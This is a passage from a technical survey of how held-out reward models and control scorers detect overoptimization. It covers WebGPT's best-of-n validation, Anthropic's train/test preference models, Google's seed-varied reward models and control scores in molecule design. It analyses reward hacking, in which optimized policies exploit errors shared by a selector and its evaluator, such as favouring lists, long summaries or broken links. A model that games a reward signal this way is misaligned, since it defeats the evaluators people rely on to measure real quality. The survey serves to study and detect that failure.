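The researchers then used validation scores in place of human ratings to study scaling. Doubling the answering model's parameter count raised the score by roughly 0.09 points, though the trend was noisy. They also studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more answers per question, and found it generally efficient to draw several answers, but not too many. They settled on best-of-4 for the 760M model, best-of-16 for the 13B model and best-of-64 for the 175B model.

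People judged these three systems afterwards and preferred the largest one's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. An error in the validation model could thus have led to a poor choice of n, but it couldn't have inflated that 56%.

The compute comparison may still favor the largest model. The selector was larger for larger answering models, while the evaluator always had 175 billion parameters. A 175B selector probably shares more errors with a 175B evaluator than a much smaller selector does. If so, the validation score would retain more of the inflation caused by selection. The experiments don't separate this effect from a real advantage of size.

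### Reinforcement learning and larger n

Nakano and colleagues call the validation model a good predictor only "when not optimizing against a reward model using RL" (reinforcement learning). Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning changes which answers the language model writes, so it can also change how the selector's scores relate to the evaluator's.

Reinforcement learning can also move much further from the original model. KL divergence is a common measure of that distance, and is zero when two models produce answers with the same probabilities. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 at n = 64, while the 175B reinforcement learning run stopped at about 12. These figures give only a rough comparison, because Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between the two methods.

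The researchers suggest that best-of-n was also safer because their comparisons came mainly from the imitation model and from best-of-n winners, which may have made the reward model harder to exploit by best-of-n than by reinforcement learning. The same probably applies to the validation model, since it was trained on the same kind of data. Contractors had already judged many answers like those it would later score, and their choices would have corrected some of the mistakes it might otherwise have shared with the selector. An evaluator trained without best-of-n winners might do worse.

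Even for best-of-n, Nakano and colleagues expected the validation model to overestimate human preference once n was large enough, because it "will eventually become overoptimized". Answers aren't selected on the validation score, but the prediction makes sense if the validation model shares errors with the reward model used for selection. Selecting for a high score from one would then favor answers that the other also overrates. Errors unique to the validation model wouldn't produce this effect, because they average out across the selected answers.

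Agreement between the two models at n = 64 is weak evidence about much larger n, because answers that both models overrate may be too rare to appear in most samples of 64. Schweisthal and colleagues studied best-of-n selection on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 questions. As n grew, the selector's score for its picks kept rising, but the share of those picks that were correct peaked and then fell. An evaluator with the same errors as that selector would not have detected the decline.

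### What the two models shared

The split gave the two models different comparisons and left nearly everything else in common. Both grew out of GPT-3. The standard recipe in the project was to build a reward model from the version of GPT-3 that had already learned from the demonstrations, so the 175B selector and the evaluator probably started from the same fine-tuned network. Eisenstein and colleagues later objected to a similar pair of reward models on the grounds that shared pretraining data limits their diversity and may hide reward hacking. (Anthropic's split of its preference data, a few months after WebGPT, had much the same structure.)

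The same contractors also labeled the data for both reward models. The project hired 56 of them, and five supplied about half of all the data. Splitting the data by comparison rather than by contractor therefore trains both models on those five people's preferences.

All the contractors worked from the same instructions. They had to judge whether an answer's references supported its claims, but they didn't have to research independently whether the claims were true. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that this rewards answers that cherry-pick convincing sources. Both reward models could learn to overrate such answers, and the contractors whose choices served as the check could overrate them too. If target quality means accuracy rather than these contractors' preferences, the validation model could match the human results perfectly and still share a large error with them.

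The WebGPT researchers drew 64 answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?" and found that most assumed a Western, often American, setting. The answer with the highest reward model score also assumed an American setting, even as it pointed out that there is no typical American wedding. Best-of-64 would have returned that answer, and a validation model built on the same base model and trained on labels from the same contractors might well have scored it highly for the same reasons.

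The human comparison can detect errors that the two reward models share but the contractors don't, such as a quirk inherited from GPT-3. With more comparisons, it can detect smaller errors. The plot marks one standard error on either side. For the 68% result, the table shows how far the evaluator could overstate the gain and still be within two standard errors of that result.

| Number of comparisons | Standard error | Highest prediction within two standard errors | Overstatement of the gain |
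|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.3 points | 74.6% | 43% |
| 500 | 2.1 points | 72.2% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 71.0% | 18% |

A validation model that overstated the gain by a factor of two would have predicted 82%, and the researchers would have noticed. One that overstated it by a fifth would have predicted 71%, which is hard to tell from 68% on a plot like this. The points at n = 4 and n = 16 are of limited help in detecting such an error because, under the normal model, shared error inflates the gain by the same proportion at every n. This scales the predicted curve without giving it a suspicious shape.

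A scale error in the validation model could also cancel the effect of the errors it shares with the selector. If the model's scores were compressed to 80% of their proper size, and shared errors inflated the gain by 25%, its prediction would match human preference exactly. Its prediction could still be wrong for another selector that shared fewer errors with it.

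## Anthropic's train and test preference models, 2022

A few months after WebGPT, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a preference dataset in half to find out how far they could trust a reward model, which they call a preference model. They trained one preference model on each half, then used the first, the train model, to train chatbots and the second, the test model, to score those chatbots.

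The experiment used reinforcement learning, not best-of-n, so the train model's scores changed the language model itself (the policy). But the test model served the same purpose as a held-out evaluator in best-of-n.

### The split and what it left in common

The dataset held about 140,000 comparisons, so each half had about 70,000. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful response when they wanted help, and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behavior. About 54,000 of the comparisons came from conversations with models that already used best-of-n, usually with n = 16.

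The preference models came in seven sizes. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, list them as 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Every preference model went through three stages of training:

1. It learned to predict text from 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages and books.
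2. It learned from public data on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, such as which of two answers was more popular. Datasets for this stage typically contain millions of pairs.
3. It learned from the crowdworkers' comparisons.

The split affected only the third stage of training. By then, the train and test models had both been trained on the same kind of text and on a much larger set of other people's preferences. The third stage made only one pass through the data, at a hundredth of the original learning rate.

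The same crowdworkers supplied both halves of the data, and early in the project about 20 people produced some 80% of it. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing links that didn't work. Both models could have learned to reward such links, and a policy that invented more of them would then have scored higher with both.

Halving the data probably reduced accuracy only slightly. A formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data implies a loss of about one percentage point, if its logarithms are natural. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the true gain a preference dataset can support grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of its size. By that rule, cutting 140,000 comparisons to 70,000 lowers the attainable gain by only about 3%. But a model trained on half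 the data should have somewhat more private error than one trained on all of it, so the experiment may overstate the private error of the models Anthropic would actually use.

### Seven policies and seven test models

Bai and colleagues ran the experiment in two ways, each with seven policies from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set-up, a single 52-billion-parameter (52B) train model trained all seven policies. In the other, each policy had a train model of the same size. All seven test models scored all seven policies throughout training, giving 49 pairings per set-up.

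To make the scores comparable, the researchers subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples. This aligns the zero points of the models' scores but doesn't put them on the same scale. The difference in scale matters less when the two models are the same size and were trained the same way on equal amounts of data.

In every case the train and test scores agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the test score lower. In the run that Bai and colleagues highlight, the divergence began after about 150,000 training samples. They plot the gap but don't quantify it.

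Under the normal model described earlier, private error opens a gap from the start, in proportion to the gain. A gap that opens late suggests that the policy has begun to write responses unlike those in the preference data, where the train model's scores are less reliable. Gao and colleagues call the first case regressional Goodhart and the second extremal Goodhart. Their example of the second is a reward model that learns that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

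Two models trained on the same crowdworkers' choices could easily share a bias toward longer responses. Bai and colleagues limited responses to 32 tokens in these runs, compared with 128 in their other reinforcement learning runs, so this bias could have little effect. The test model may therefore have been more reliable in this experiment than it would be for long answers.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar design, with one judge for training and a stronger judge from another model family for evaluation. It treats divergence between the two judges' score curves as the sign of reward hacking. A fixed bias in one judge can't make the curves diverge. The paper doesn't interpret the size of the gap, since the stronger judge isn't ground truth either.

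#### Are larger preference models more robust?

Bai and colleagues conclude that larger preference models are more robust, and offer two main pieces of evidence from these runs. The first is that, after 200,000 training samples, scores from larger test models rose more steeply with policy size, which the researchers take as a sign that these models are better at telling good policies from bad ones. This is fairly weak evidence, because a more accurate preference model tends to spread its scores out more, so some of the steeper slope may be a difference in scale. A model can also separate policies sharply while rewarding the wrong things.

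Comparing the two set-ups gives better evidence, because the train model changes while the policy size stays the same. Policies trained against smaller preference models eventually scored poorly on the 52B test model. Even so, as in WebGPT's comparison of model sizes, the large evaluator may give the large train model's policies higher scores partly because it shares more errors with that model. Some of the smaller runs were also unstable. The researchers blame this on the preference data, which came almost entirely from 52B language models and so contained few responses like those a small policy writes.

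### What a gap is evidence of

Bai and colleagues describe the test model in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They introduce the experiments as inconclusive because the train and test models "may exhibit correlated robustness failures". But when they explain the divergence, they write that the test model "doesn't suffer from this problem", because it learned from data that neither the policy nor the train model had seen.

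The second statement is right in the narrow sense that the policy never trained on the test model's scores, so it could not learn to exploit errors that only the test model makes. But the test model may well share some of the errors that the policy did exploit. Bai and colleagues attribute the preference models' unreliability at high scores to a lack of high-scoring responses in the data, and a random split leaves both halves with the same shortage.

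One of their examples illustrates the same point with two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work. The first is an admission of ignorance, and the second is a detailed explanation with subtle mistakes. The preference models strongly preferred the second. Bai and colleagues suggest this happened because people wrote these responses, whereas the preference models were trained only on responses written by language models. If so, training on the other half of the data wouldn't have helped.

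As in best-of-n, a gap between the train and test scores points to private error. Here that means the policy has overfit to quirks of the train model, which come from chance features of that model's half of the data or from random choices made during its fine-tuning. Agreement between the scores is not evidence of quality, because shared error could produce it too.

For example, suppose the train score has risen by 3.0 points and the test score by 2.4, on a common scale. If shared error has raised the scores or left them unchanged, the train score overstates the improvement by at least 0.6. The true improvement could be 2.4, 1.0 or negative. If both scores had risen by 3.0, the true improvement would be just as uncertain.

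Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from the course on training with human feedback, distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization. In overfitting, performance improves on the training data and gets worse on held-out data, though both measure the same task. In overoptimization, the score improves even on held-out data, but it was the wrong thing to measure. Lambert presents the train/test experiment as an example of measuring overoptimization, but by the lecture's definitions it mainly detects overfitting, because any mistake that runs through the whole dataset is in both halves.

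### Where crowdworkers disagreed with the scores

Bai and colleagues say a more rigorous test would have people compare copies of the policy saved at different points in training. They did this for a later policy, whose training data included new comparisons collected roughly every week. They reported the results on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, where a one-point difference in preference-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

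Crowdworkers found that the policy had improved substantially, but by significantly less than its preference model predicted. To find out why, the researchers computed the Elo scores in four ways.

| Elo estimate | Text | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | One new response to each held-out prompt | Preference model's average score |
| Average on crowdworker data | The crowdworkers' actual conversations | Preference model's average score |
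| Ranking on crowdworker data | The same conversations | Preference model's choice between each pair |
| Crowdworker preferences | The same conversations | Crowdworkers' choice between each pair |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the distribution shift from held-out prompts to actual conversations explains a significant part of the discrepancy, but they again give no percentage. For a held-out prompt, the policy adds one response to a conversation whose earlier responses came from other models. When crowdworkers test two policies, those two policies write all the responses.

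Replacing average scores with pairwise choices made little difference, so the researchers' concern that score differences might not add up properly turned out not to matter much. If A beats B by two points and B beats C by two points, the scores imply that people would choose A over C about 98% of the time, which may be too high. The remaining discrepancy is between the preference model's choices and the crowdworkers' choices on the same conversations, so it better measures the preference model's own mistakes.

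A held-out preference model would not have detected the distribution shift. It would have scored the same responses as the train model, and both predictions would have been off because the prompts were unrepresentative.

These results also don't show how much of the train model's inflation a test model removes. Measuring that requires a train score, a test score and human judgments of the same policy. The split-data runs lacked the human judgments, and the analysis of the later policy had no test model. The crowdworkers in that analysis also came from the same pool that supplied the training labels, so their judgments could contain the same biases. When Anthropic researchers labeled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

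### The objection from shared pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues object that both preference models started from base models trained on the same pretraining data. This limits how different the two can be, so the gap between their scores may understate reward hacking. Their experiments support the objection: reward models with a different pretraining seed from the selector's rated the answers it chose lower than reward models with the same seed did.

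The objection is sound, since errors that both models take from their base model don't show up in the gap. But it doesn't show how much reward hacking Anthropic missed. That depends on how many of the 52B models' errors came from pretraining, and nobody trained a second 52B base model to measure this.

The 49 pairings give only limited evidence about shared errors, even though test models of different sizes have different base networks. If a 13B test model gave a 52B model's policy a lower score than a 52B test model did, part of the difference could come from errors that the two 52B models share. But the 13B model is also less accurate and may spread its scores out less, which would lower the measured gain. All seven base models also learned from the same distribution of text, so changing the size removes only some of what they have in common.

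### From reinforcement learning to best-of-n

The reasoning about the gap also applies to best-of-n, because it requires only that the evaluator's scores played no part in the optimization. The point at which the gap opened, 150,000 training samples, has no equivalent value of n, because it is a count of responses used to update a policy.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, so it doesn't provide a conversion between them either. Gao and colleagues found a closer match when they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, meaning scores from the reward model being optimized. The gold reward model's scores then followed similar but not identical curves. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score. If the same holds for Anthropic's models, a researcher could check how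 far the train score had risen during reinforcement learning when the test score began to lag, and whether best-of-n ever raises the selector's score that far.

Some evidence suggests that the early part of training resembles best-of-n. Bai and colleagues found that the preference model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and noted that best-of-n behaves similarly. Aouad and colleagues found that their rule about dataset size held both for best-of-n and for another method that shifts a policy toward high-scoring answers. The analogy is weakest late in training, when the policy may write responses that the original model would almost never produce.

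Anthropic also tested best-of-n directly by having crowdworkers rate responses from a 52B language model. A 52B preference model selected each response from n samples, with n = 1, 4, 16 or 64, and larger values of n clearly did better. This is good evidence that selection was still helping at n = 64, at least by the crowdworkers' standards. Bai and colleagues didn't report how a held-out preference model scored the selected responses, so we can't tell from this test whether such a model would have predicted the size of the improvement.

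## Google's 25 reward models from different seeds, 2023

At Google, Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much sharing a base model affects a held-out score, using much smaller models than Anthropic's. They pretrained several base models that differed only in their random seed, trained reward models from each, and had the reward models score one another's best-of-n winners. This reverses the OpenAI and Anthropic splits, since all the reward models for a task learned from the same comparisons while the pretraining varied.

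### Five base models, fine-tuned five times each

The base models were T5s, an older Google design, with 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five of each size with different seeds. The pretraining seed changed both the initial weights and the sample of web text, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They then fine-tuned each base model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

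Google's researchers tested best-of-n on two tasks. In TL;DR, a 770M-parameter T5 model summarizes Reddit posts, and the selector chooses among up to 64 summaries. In Helpfulness, a small version of Google's PaLM 2 writes the next turn of a conversation, and the selector chooses among up to 32 answers. The researchers trained the Helpfulness reward models on half of a set of 44,000 comparisons released by Anthropic.

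The 25 models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, so accuracy alone gave little reason to prefer one seed to another. The 3B models averaged 71.4% on TL;DR (standard deviation 0.8 percentage points) and 69.2% on Helpfulness (standard deviation 0.6).

### Three scores for the same winner

Each winner received scores from its own selector, from other reward models with the same pretraining seed, and from reward models with different pretraining seeds. These are the average scores for the 3B models on TL;DR.

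| n | Selector | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At n = 64, the gain is 2.21 points as measured by the selector, 1.96 by evaluators with the same pretraining seed as the selector, and 1.68 by evaluators with a different one. The reward models serve as both selectors and evaluators, so differences in scale between individual models should largely average out.

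If the different-seed evaluators don't underrate the winners, the selector overstates the true gain by at least 0.53 points. Same-seed evaluators remove only 0.25 points of this inflation, leaving at least 53% of it in place. If another 0.3 points of the measured gain are error that all 25 models share, the total inflation is 0.83 points, of which same-seed evaluators leave 70% and different-seed evaluators leave 36%.

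The same calculation for the other sizes and for Helpfulness gives the following results at the largest n.

| Task and size | Same-seed gain, as share of reported gain | Different-seed gain, as share of reported gain | Minimum share of inflation that a same-seed evaluator leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 94% | 80% | 73% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 92% | 74% | 71% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 89% | 76% | 53% |
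| Helpfulness, 220M | 92% | 78% | 64% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 90% | 79% | 52% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 89% | 81% | 41% |

So a second reward model fine-tuned from the selector's base model on the same data is a weak held-out check. It misses at least 41% to 73% of the inflation, depending on the task and model size.

The gap between same-seed and different-seed scores doesn't disappear with scale in these models, as Eisenstein and colleagues emphasize, but the trend is mixed. On TL;DR the gap goes from 0.21 points at 220M to 0.40 at 770M and 0.28 at 3B, while on Helpfulness it shrinks from 0.23 to 0.17 to 0.13. The fine-tuning seed matters more as the models grow. On TL;DR the difference between the selector's score and the same-seed score rises from 0.08 points at 220M to 0.25 at 3B. Three sizes, the largest of them small by current standards, are too few to predict how large either effect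 would be in a modern reward model.

### How often two models pick the same answer

Two reward models with different pretraining seeds choose the same best answer out of 16 less than half the time, in both tasks and at every model size. For the 3B models on TL;DR, the rate is 40%, compared with 57% for models with the same pretraining seed and about 6% for random picks.

Disagreement over which summary is best matters less than it may seem, because the top few may be almost equally good. A 3B model with a different seed gives the selector's best-of-16 summary an average score of 2.02, compared with 2.45 for its own top-scoring summary and 0.67 for an ordinary one. By its scores, the selector's choice therefore achieves about three quarters of the possible gain over an ordinary summary.

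The normal model from earlier fits these disagreements surprisingly well. If two models' scores are normal and correlate at ρ, they put a random pair of answers in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

When both models' scores have the same spread, ρ equals the ratio of measured to reported gain. For the 3B models on TL;DR at n = 2, that ratio is 0.76 when the two models have different pretraining seeds and 0.90 when they share one. The formula predicts that the models will agree on 77.7% and 85.6% of pairs, respectively, and they actually agree on 78.1% and 85.9%. Up to n = 64, the seed-specific errors therefore look like ordinary noise spread over all the answers. There is no sign of a rare kind of answer that one model greatly overrates and the others don't, though a sample of 64 would often miss such an answer.

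### Why the base model affects the score

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it reliably produces models that do well on held-out data resembling the training data but behave differently from one another on unfamiliar data. Something other than the training data then determines how a model treats an unfamiliar case.

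For example, suppose annotators usually prefer summaries that are both longer and more complete. A reward model can predict their choices about equally well on similar summaries by rewarding length, completeness or some mixture of the two. But these models would give very different scores to a long summary that leaves out the main point. Which mixture a reward model learns probably depends on which features its base model already represents clearly. Two reward models with the same base model start with the same features, so they are likely to learn similar mixtures.

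The accuracy figures alone don't establish this. Even on familiar data, two models that are each right on 71.4% of comparisons could disagree on as many as 57% of them if they were wrong about different ones. The reinforcement learning runs provide better evidence. Every 2,000 training steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per post and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings agreed less as training moved the policy away from its starting point, especially when the penalty for moving was low. Agreement was also substantially lower between models with different pretraining seeds.

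The same explanation fits an earlier negative result from Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They started every reward model in a group from the same pretrained model, gave each a new random scoring layer, and trained each on a separate random sample of about half the comparisons. They hoped that disagreement within the group would show which comparisons were most worth labeling, but choosing comparisons this way did no better than choosing at random. They suspected that the shared pretrained model had made the reward models too similar. The Google results make that more plausible. They also suggest that splitting the preference data, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, may not produce very different models either, though Google's experiment did not test such a split directly.

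#### Later experiments

Later work has tested parts of this explanation without repeating the comparison of pretraining seeds. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) found in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* that reward models can disagree substantially even when they share a base model. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B with one scoring layer, added nine more, froze the rest of the network and trained all ten layers on the same preferences. On each of four sets of test answers, the median variance of the ten scores for one answer was above 3.8, or a standard deviation of nearly 2 points. The gap between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied widely across the ten layers, so their scores differed by more than a constant.

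This doesn't contradict the Google result, because two scorers can have both large errors of their own and large errors in common. All ten layers take the same 2,048 features as input, so none of them can respond to anything the frozen network fails to represent. Some of the disagreement may also come from the layers' random starting values, since they trained for only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate. The experiment shows that scorers with a common base model can still disagree, but it doesn't compare them with scorers built on other base models.

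The base model seems to matter as well as the seed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama differ from those built on Gemma even when the preference data are the same. Afrin and Shihab's results don't add to this comparison, because both of their two-judge panels came from a single model family.

### A larger T5 and a prompted PaLM 2

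The 25 reward models can't show how much of the different-seed gain is real, since they were all trained on the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used two other evaluators. The first was T5-XXL, a larger public T5 they fine-tuned on the same preference data. It was more accurate than the 3B models, at 79.5% on TL;DR and 71.5% on Helpfulness. Because its errors might still correlate with the selectors', they also prompted PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those preferences, to compare each selected answer with an ordinary one. PaLM 2 made each comparison eight times in each order, and the majority of the 16 verdicts decided the winner.

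#### A check on the seed-specific part

The lower scores from reward models with different seeds might not be a correction, because the selector might detect some real quality that those models miss. Their scores would then be too low. The researchers' results for averaged selectors help address this objection. Averaging five reward models with different pretraining seeds dilutes whatever is specific to one seed. If that were mostly an ability to detect real quality, the averaged selector would choose worse answers.

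Averaging the scores of five reward models selected better summaries than using one model, at least according to T5-XXL. With 3B reward models on TL;DR and n = 64, T5-XXL scored the selected summary above an ordinary one on 85.3% of posts when a single model made the selection. This rose to 87.3% with an average of five models that shared a pretraining seed, and to 90.0% when the five had different pretraining seeds.

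The normal model also predicts the relative size of these improvements. Averaging five models cuts the variance of the parts of their scores that they don't share to a fifth. This lowers the standard deviation of the averaged score, and the gain measured by an outside evaluator rises in inverse proportion. For the 3B models on TL;DR, averaging across pretraining seeds should raise the gain by 11.3%, and averaging within one pretraining seed should raise it by 4.9%, a ratio of 2.3. T5-XXL's scores for the winners rose by 0.246 and 0.110 points, a ratio of 2.2. The other combinations also match fairly well.

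| Task and size | Predicted ratio of improvements | Ratio in T5-XXL's scores |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| TL;DR, 770M | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| TL;DR, 3B | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The predictions use only the 25 models' scores for one another's winners, which did not involve T5-XXL. This makes it quite likely that the seed-specific part of a score is mostly error. It is not evidence about errors common to all 25 models, because T5-XXL may share them, in which case they would look like quality in both columns.

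PaLM 2's ratings of best-of-n outputs broadly matched these results. On both tasks, it rated outputs chosen by single 3B reward models significantly worse than those chosen by averaging several models. On TL;DR, it also rated outputs higher when the averaged models came from different pretraining seeds than when they shared one. On Helpfulness, this difference wasn't significant.

#### Where the evaluators disagreed

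The two evaluators disagreed mainly about reinforcement learning. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization, with policies winning less often as they moved further from their starting point. T5-XXL's scores were more favorable. For example, its average score for policies trained against a single 3B reward model on TL;DR rose from 0.79 to 1.73 when the researchers made the penalty for moving away from the starting point ten times weaker.

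Eisenstein and colleagues take this as a sign that an evaluator can overestimate performance when it was trained on the same preference data as the selector. That interpretation is reasonable, and the result is the experiment's best evidence that shared preferences inflate a held-out score. But PaLM 2 has its own biases. If annotators prefer long summaries and PaLM 2 is biased against them, it would rate a policy lower for producing what the annotators wanted. Deciding between these explanations would require human ratings of the same outputs, but the researchers used only automatic evaluators.

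T5-XXL caught many errors despite the shared data. On Helpfulness, when a single 220M reward model trained the policy, weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the score T5-XXL gave the policy from 1.43 to −0.35. With a single 3B reward model, the same change raised the score from 1.59 to 2.32. The 3B model may be a better reward model, or its errors may be more like those of T5-XXL.

### Faults that every seed rewards

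A reward model from a different pretraining seed can't expose an error that all the reward models make. In one real example, every reward model the researchers show gave an above-average score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the user's question. To find more systematic cases, they looked for ways in which policies trained by reinforcement learning with 770M reward models had drifted far from the preference data. They compared policies trained against single models with a policy trained against the average of five models from different pretraining seeds.

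On TL;DR, the policy trained against the average wrote summaries about twice as long as before, and the longest passage it copied from the post also doubled. Preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than rejected ones and contained only slightly more copying, so optimization had greatly exaggerated two weak tendencies. On a third task, which rewarded summaries for being factually consistent with a news article, the policies wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less room for factual errors.

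On Helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50% for the averaged reward and for three of its five members. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data, so checking the annotators' choices for a bias toward lists would have revealed nothing. The reward models may have learned to reward something that often accompanies a list, or the preference may come from pretraining on similar text. A held-out reward model with another seed would probably have scored the lists highly too.

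The researchers suggest that the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Disagreement among reward models is a useful warning for answers that resemble the training data and are hard to rank. Far from the training data, all the models may continue the same trend, such as "longer is better", and so agree.

Adding more seeds wouldn't remove the errors that the reward models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as one averages more reward models from independent training runs, the optimal policy for their average approaches the optimal policy for the expected score over all such runs. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. If that expected score is biased, the final policy is optimized for the bias. Similarly, averaging the scores of evaluators trained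 from a hundred seeds would give a very precise estimate of the winner's expected score, but the estimate would still contain every error the evaluators share.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the judgments of several evaluator models and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with checkable answers. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

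All of these faults appeared under reinforcement learning, which can make a policy write lists or long summaries far more often. Best-of-n can't double the length of a summary unless some of the samples are that long. But if a policy formats 8% of its answers as lists, as in the Helpfulness data, 93% of sets of 32 samples will contain at least one list. A selector that overrates lists could then choose one for almost every prompt, and an evaluator with the same fault would also score it too highly.

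## Control scores in molecule design: what a gap between two scorers proves

Chemists who design drugs by computer use the same kind of check, and two groups have disagreed about what it shows. The selector is a classifier that predicts whether a molecule acts on a particular protein, and a search program looks for molecules that the classifier scores highly. A second classifier, which is not used in the search, then gives those molecules a control score. A laboratory can measure whether a molecule is active, but most studies don't include laboratory tests.

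### Three classifiers and one search

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues set up control scores in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019). They took data on three proteins, EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2, from ChEMBL, a public database of published activity measurements. For each protein, they randomly split the molecules into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules and trained three classifiers.

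| Score | Training data | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization score | First half | Selector |
| Model control score | First half, different random seed | Evaluator |
| Data control score | Second half | Evaluator |

Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the fraction of trees that classified the molecule as active. The model control resembles a reward model with a new fine-tuning seed, and the data control resembles Anthropic's test model.

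The researchers ran three search programs ten times each on every protein. The first mutates and recombines molecules and keeps the best. The second is a small language model that writes molecules as text strings and learns from its highest-scoring ones. The third moves a swarm of points through a neural network's numerical map of possible molecules. All three use the scores to create new molecules, so they are more like reinforcement learning than best-of-n.

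The optimization score rose during the search, while both control scores lagged behind it and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting the selector's biases. They attributed a gap between the optimization score and the model control score to quirks of one particular random forest, and said a gap to the data control score can also come from accidents of one half of the data. The new molecules also resembled those in the first half more than those in the second, which seemed to confirm their conclusion. They advised stopping a search once the control scores stop rising.

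### Disagreement before any search

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, replied that this conclusion assumes, without testing, that the three classifiers would agree about high-scoring molecules if no search had taken place. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee such agreement, especially with datasets as small as these.

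| Protein | Molecules | Active molecules | Actives in each training half, after a tenth is held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR | 842 | 40 | about 18 |
| JAK2 | 667 | 140 | about 63 |
| DRD2 | 842 | 59 | about 27 |

To test the assumption, Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset before training any classifier. Few of the held-out molecules had high optimization scores, so they enlarged the set tenfold with close variants, made by swapping the chemical groups attached to a ring. The variants had no activity measurements, but comparing two classifiers' scores doesn't require any.

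The optimization and data control scores already differed on these molecules, and the difference grew with the optimization score. Among the highest-scoring molecules, it averaged about 0.3 for each of the three proteins. On EGFR, the highest optimization scores were between 0.5 and 0.6, while the same molecules had data control scores below 0.2.

This is regression toward the mean, and it is severe on EGFR. About 5% of the EGFR molecules are active, so an ordinary molecule should score around 0.05. A molecule with an optimization score of 0.55 is then 0.50 above average on the selector, but at most 0.15 above average on the data control. Less than a third of that 0.50 margin carries over, compared with three quarters in the earlier normal example. A search that only found more molecules of the ordinary high-scoring kind would therefore produce a wide gap between the two scores without exploiting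 anything new.

### The adjusted-expectation test

Langevin and colleagues then asked whether the gap during the search was larger than this ordinary disagreement. Their test has four steps.

1. Divide the range of optimization scores into 25 equal bins, and record the control scores of the held-out molecules in each bin.
2. At a given stage of the search, take the optimization score of each new molecule and draw ten control scores at random from the matching bin.
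3. Pool the draws and find the range that contains 95% of them, called a tolerance interval.
4. Check whether the search's actual control scores fall below that range.

The center of the range is an adjusted expectation:

expected control score = Σ (fraction of the search's molecules in bin b) × (average control score of held-out molecules in bin b),

with the sum running over the bins. It is the control score one would predict from the optimization scores alone if the new molecules behaved like ordinary ones.

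Neither control's scores ever fell below the tolerance intervals. On two of the three proteins, EGFR and DRD2, the resemblance to the first half of the data also had an ordinary explanation, because the top-scoring 5% of held-out molecules were already much more similar to the first half than to the second.

The test is lenient, though, because the intervals describe individual molecules, whereas the curves that Langevin and colleagues compared with them are averages over whole runs, which vary much less. Suppose ordinary molecules at some optimization score have control scores that average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The tolerance interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.50, but the average of 100 such molecules should almost always be between 0.28 and 0.32. A search whose molecules averaged 0.15 would be well below that range and still pass the test.

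The reference data also include few active molecules, which matter most here. The held-out EGFR set has about four among its roughly 84 molecules, and the variants are too similar to their parents to count as independent evidence. If a search reaches optimization scores above those of any held-out molecule, there are no reference molecules with scores that high to compare its results with.

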